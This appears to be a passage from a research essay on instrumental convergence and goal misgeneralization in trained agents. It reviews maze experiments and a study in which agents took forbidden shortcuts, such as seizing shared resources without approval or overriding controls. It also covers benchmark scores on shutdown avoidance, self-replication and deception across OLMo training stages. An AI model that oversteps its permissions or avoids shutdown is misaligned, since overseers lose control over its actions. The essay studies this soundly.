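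In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built a game similar to keys and chests, in which most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and a few had 10 keys and 3 chests. With standard training, agents still gave keys too much priority unless at least about 10% of the mazes had surplus keys. In another of their maze games, 1% was enough to prevent a similar error.

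They also prove a theorem that helps explain these thresholds. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and chasing keys is a mistake in a fraction α of the training mazes. An agent that always chases keys loses at most 1 in each of those mazes and nothing in the rest, so its average loss is at most α. If training stops once the agent's average score is within ε of the best possible, and α is no larger than ε, then training may stop at an agent that always chases keys. The theorem does not show that this is likely.

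By the same reasoning, breadth indirectly affects persistence. If web access helps on 95% of training tasks, the agent can learn to leave it alone from at most 5% of them. In the earlier example, a request for access lowered reward by 0.05 through lost time and tokens. An agent that always asks would then lose only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 in average reward through useless requests, which is a very weak incentive to learn when not to ask. Persistence is therefore more plausible when a resource helps on a high share of tasks, but the agent might still learn when not to ask, especially if useless requests lower reward by more or the tasks are easy to tell apart.

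Thorstad doubts that the keys-and-chests result would apply to language models, since any current model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. But a model may still make mistakes that it can explain. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an older experiment in which the language model Gopher evaluated arithmetic expressions and could ask for the values of unknown variables. It asked redundant questions even when there were no unknowns, apparently because it had learned to ask at least one.

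In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-OSS-20B, on grid mazes described in text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key. With no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Some of those pickups may be accidental, because the agent takes the key by stepping on its square. When the key lay on one of two equally short paths, the model picked it up in 67.3% of runs, compared with about half for an agent with no preference.

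The useless key thus seems to attract the model somewhat. But Arghal and colleagues didn't train the model on these mazes, so the attraction may come from text about games where keys are useful. To attribute the attraction to reward, a researcher would have to compare the model before and after training.

### Useful shortcuts and useless ones

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested more realistic agents. Each of its seven computing tasks had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking shared resources without approval or overriding a control that would have stopped the work. The eight conditions differed in, for example, whether the rules forbade the shortcut, whether the shortcut was useful and whether the official procedure could succeed. Ten models attempted every combination of task and condition three times, for 1,680 runs.

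Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The table gives the rate in six of the conditions, calculated from the published counts and differences. Each condition had 210 runs.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut (%) |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, official procedure works | 1.9 |
| Forbidden, task described as critical | 1.9 |
| Forbidden, official procedure blocked | 17.6 |
| Rules vague | 6.7 |
| Permitted and useful | 8.1 |
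| Permitted but useless | 0.5 |

Blocking the official procedure had by far the largest effect. Usefulness also mattered, since agents took a permitted shortcut in 17 runs when it helped and in only one when it didn't. Agents that valued the extra resources or control for their own sake would probably have taken the shortcut in both conditions, so the result is evidence against persistence for these shortcuts.

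The traces also suggest that agents were trying to finish the task. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues confirmed a task-directed shortcut in 83 of the 86 cases. In 74 of those, the agent had tried the official procedure first, and in 69 it had opened the rules or another document that set out the limits. So agents didn't always obey rules they knew, which weakens Thorstad's argument from what models say in conversation.

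Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, with rates of about 17% each, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 73 cases. The shortcuts served the same purpose for every model, so their usefulness can't explain why some models took them and others didn't. In a follow-up with the Gemini models on the three tasks with the highest rates, a small change to the instructions, a reminder of the rules, reduced shortcuts from 13 of 18 runs to 4 of 18 when the official procedure was blocked.

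These results can't confirm or refute a prediction from breadth scores, because the developers haven't published the training mixtures. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also caution that they observed behaviour, not the goals behind it.

### Instrumental reasoning across training stages

Researchers can follow instrumental reasoning through training if a model's developers release saved versions from each stage. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think. After the initial language modelling, the model's training had three stages: imitation of example answers, learning from pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

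Every version responded to the same 76 written scenarios from the InstrumentalEval benchmark, on themes such as avoiding shutdown, self-replication and deceiving people. GPT-4o judged whether each response showed instrumental reasoning.

| Training stage | Responses judged instrumental (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0 | 15.8–35.5 |
| After preference pairs | 38.2 | 27.6–48.7 |
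| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1 | 34.2–57.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4 | 13.2–31.6 |
| Final version | 11.8 | 5.3–19.7 |

The later decline is clearer than the early rise in reinforcement learning. The rate was already 38.2% when that stage began and rose to 46.1%. That increase is only six scenarios, measured at the highest of 13 intermediate versions, so it could easily be chance. Between the end of imitation and the final version, 13 scenarios changed from instrumental to not instrumental and 3 changed the other way. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5% after imitation to 22.4% at the end.

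The benchmark measures what a model writes about a scenario, not what it does with real access to resources. The judge, GPT-4o, is another weakness, because a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with it on only 69% of responses on average and 55% at the peak. Responses were also limited to 1,024 tokens. Reasoning models often write more as training proceeds, so some later responses may have been cut off before the model described a plan.

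Even a perfect benchmark would not have tested whether agents learn to pursue broadly useful resources, because, as Alparslan and colleagues point out, rewards for correct mathematics or code give little direct incentive to acquire resources. The decline in instrumental reasoning is therefore evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always increases it, but not against the narrower prediction that training which rewards acquiring resources will do so.

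### Testing the whole inference

The missing experiment would calculate breadth scores from a known training mixture and check whether they predict which resources the trained agent seeks when those resources are useless. It could have four steps:

1. Build a mixture with about ten resources that the agent can obtain at a small cost, such as a document archive, extra tokens or permission to run code. Include one that never helps.
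2. Measure each resource's effect on every task, weight the effects by training attempts, and count the families of tasks it helps. Record how often the agent obtains it and what reward follows.
3. Train the agent, then give it new tasks on which each resource is available but measurably useless.
4. Compare how often the agent seeks each resource with how often the untrained model does, and check whether the increases follow the breadth scores.

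The agent should be able to tell that the resource won't help. Otherwise, asking for it may be sensible caution, since an agent fixing an unfamiliar bug can't know in advance that the archive contains nothing relevant.

The mixture also has to separate breadth from frequency. A resource that helps with many families of tasks usually helps in many attempts, so the agent gets more practice at obtaining it. One group of copies could train on a mixture where the archive helps with twenty families, and another where it helps with a single family sampled twenty times as often. Both groups would need the same number of rewarded acquisitions. If the first group seeks the archive more when it is useless, breadth itself has an effect. If the groups don't differ but seeking increases with the number of rewarded acquisitions, a researcher should rely on attempt weights and ignore the number of families.

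A single training run with ten resources would not be convincing, because a rank correlation between breadth and seeking would have to exceed about 0.65 to be distinguishable from zero. Several runs that swap the resources' roles would give more data and show whether agents seek the archive because it was useful in training or because language models tend to seek archives anyway.

The closest work so far is by Brown and Young, who used only an agent's training history to predict which of two objects it would choose, across 276 pairings. They used one simple model with 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents. A model fitted only to agents trained in one stage also predicted the choices of agents trained in two. However, the objects were the rewarded goals themselves rather than means to other goals, and all the agents were small image-processing networks in mazes.

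They found that preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, so a breadth score based only on the final training mixture could miss tendencies the agent had learned earlier. But a version of their model that ignored the order of the stages predicted almost as well as the full one. If that also holds for language-model agents, a researcher could pool the tasks from all stages without modeling their order.
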